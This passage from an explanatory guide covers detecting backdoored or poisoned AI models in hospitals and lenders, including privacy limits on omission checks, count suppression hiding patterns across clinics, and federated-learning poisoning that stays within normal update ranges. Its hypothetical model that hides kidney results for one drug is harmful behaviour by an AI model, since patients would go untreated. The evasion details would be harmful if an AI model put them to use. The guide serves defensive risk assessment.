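HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can both allow such checks. Abtahi and colleagues read the laws as letting hospitals process data for their own operations or for legitimate security purposes, provided they have a formal monitoring procedure and a documented reason. They consider these requirements operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. Before deploying the model, a hospital can have its privacy officer approve a routine check of omissions, broken down by drug. The staff who run the check don't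 need patients' names.

Checks across institutions are harder because privacy rules can limit what each institution shares. Suppose each of 50 clinics has four Tarvexil patients a year with a poor kidney result, and the backdoor hides two of the four results at each clinic. Two omissions at one clinic prove little, but the combined records would show 100 omissions among 200 patients, when ordinary mistakes at a rate of 2% would cause about four. If a privacy rule requires each clinic to withhold any count below five, all 50 will leave out their Tarvexil figures and the combined data won't show the pattern.

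The clinics could instead send their counts to a trusted body that publishes only the totals. They could also use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The FDA draft suggests this technique for training models, but it can add up counts too. Setting it up takes technical skill, and it can't correct false numbers that a clinic enters.

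Privacy can also make poisoning harder to trace during training. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of one hospital among 50 that adds 250 poisoned records to its 20,000 honest ones. The poisoned records make up only 0.025% of the combined data, and the other hospitals can't inspect them. Developers can combine the changes in a way that gives unusual ones little influence, but the researchers warn that a skilled attacker can keep the poisoned changes within the normal range.

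*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends an existing permission to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, including bias that could affect people's health and safety. The permission originally covered companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and now also covers organisations that use them, as well as other AI systems. Organisations may use the data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. A hospital might argue that errors concentrated on one drug qualify, but it should get legal advice before relying on that.

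### When to delay or refuse a deployment

The FDA (2026) has asked for comments on how to assess the risk of medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. For backdoors, a buyer should also ask who could have altered the model or its training data.

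Ordinary controls are enough when the model comes from a known developer, something other than the model checks its important answers, and the organisation could withstand the damage from repeated wrong answers. The hospital with the hosted summariser meets these conditions if it checks abnormal results against the laboratory system. Paired tests of the hospital's drug list are still worthwhile because they also find accidental errors.

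Delaying the model can also lead to missed results. The hospital's clinicians miss about 1,000 poor kidney results a year when they use the model. If they would miss 1,500 by reading the notes themselves, postponing the model for a year would add 500 missed results, far more than the 25 from the Tarvexil backdoor. If they would miss only 500 without the model, the hospital should reject it because of its ordinary errors, regardless of the risk of an attack.

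A delay makes sense when the organisation can close a specific gap in a reasonable time. Such gaps include a training file that anyone could edit, a supplier that hasn't said which base model it used, and a paired test with an unexplained result. A model that omits the kidney result from 19 of 20 Tarvexil notes is unfit for use even if nobody proves an attack.

The lender in the earlier example should delay automatic approvals until it has checked the supplier's loan files. For each dealer, it could compare ten approved applications with records of loans paid out. If 60 of Norbeck's 200 approvals were false, as in the bank example, checking ten would have a 97% chance of finding at least one false approval. Meanwhile, a loan officer could make each decision using the model's recommendations.

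A buyer is justified in refusing a model when the possible harm is severe, the model acts without effective review, and the buyer can't establish who trained it. A model from an anonymous publisher that sets drug doses directly would meet all three conditions. Passing the hospital's tests shouldn't change the decision, since the publisher could have chosen as the trigger a combination of details that the tests never included. A small lender that a $440,000 loss would bankrupt would also be justified in refusing a model if it can neither verify the model's origin nor limit what the model approves.
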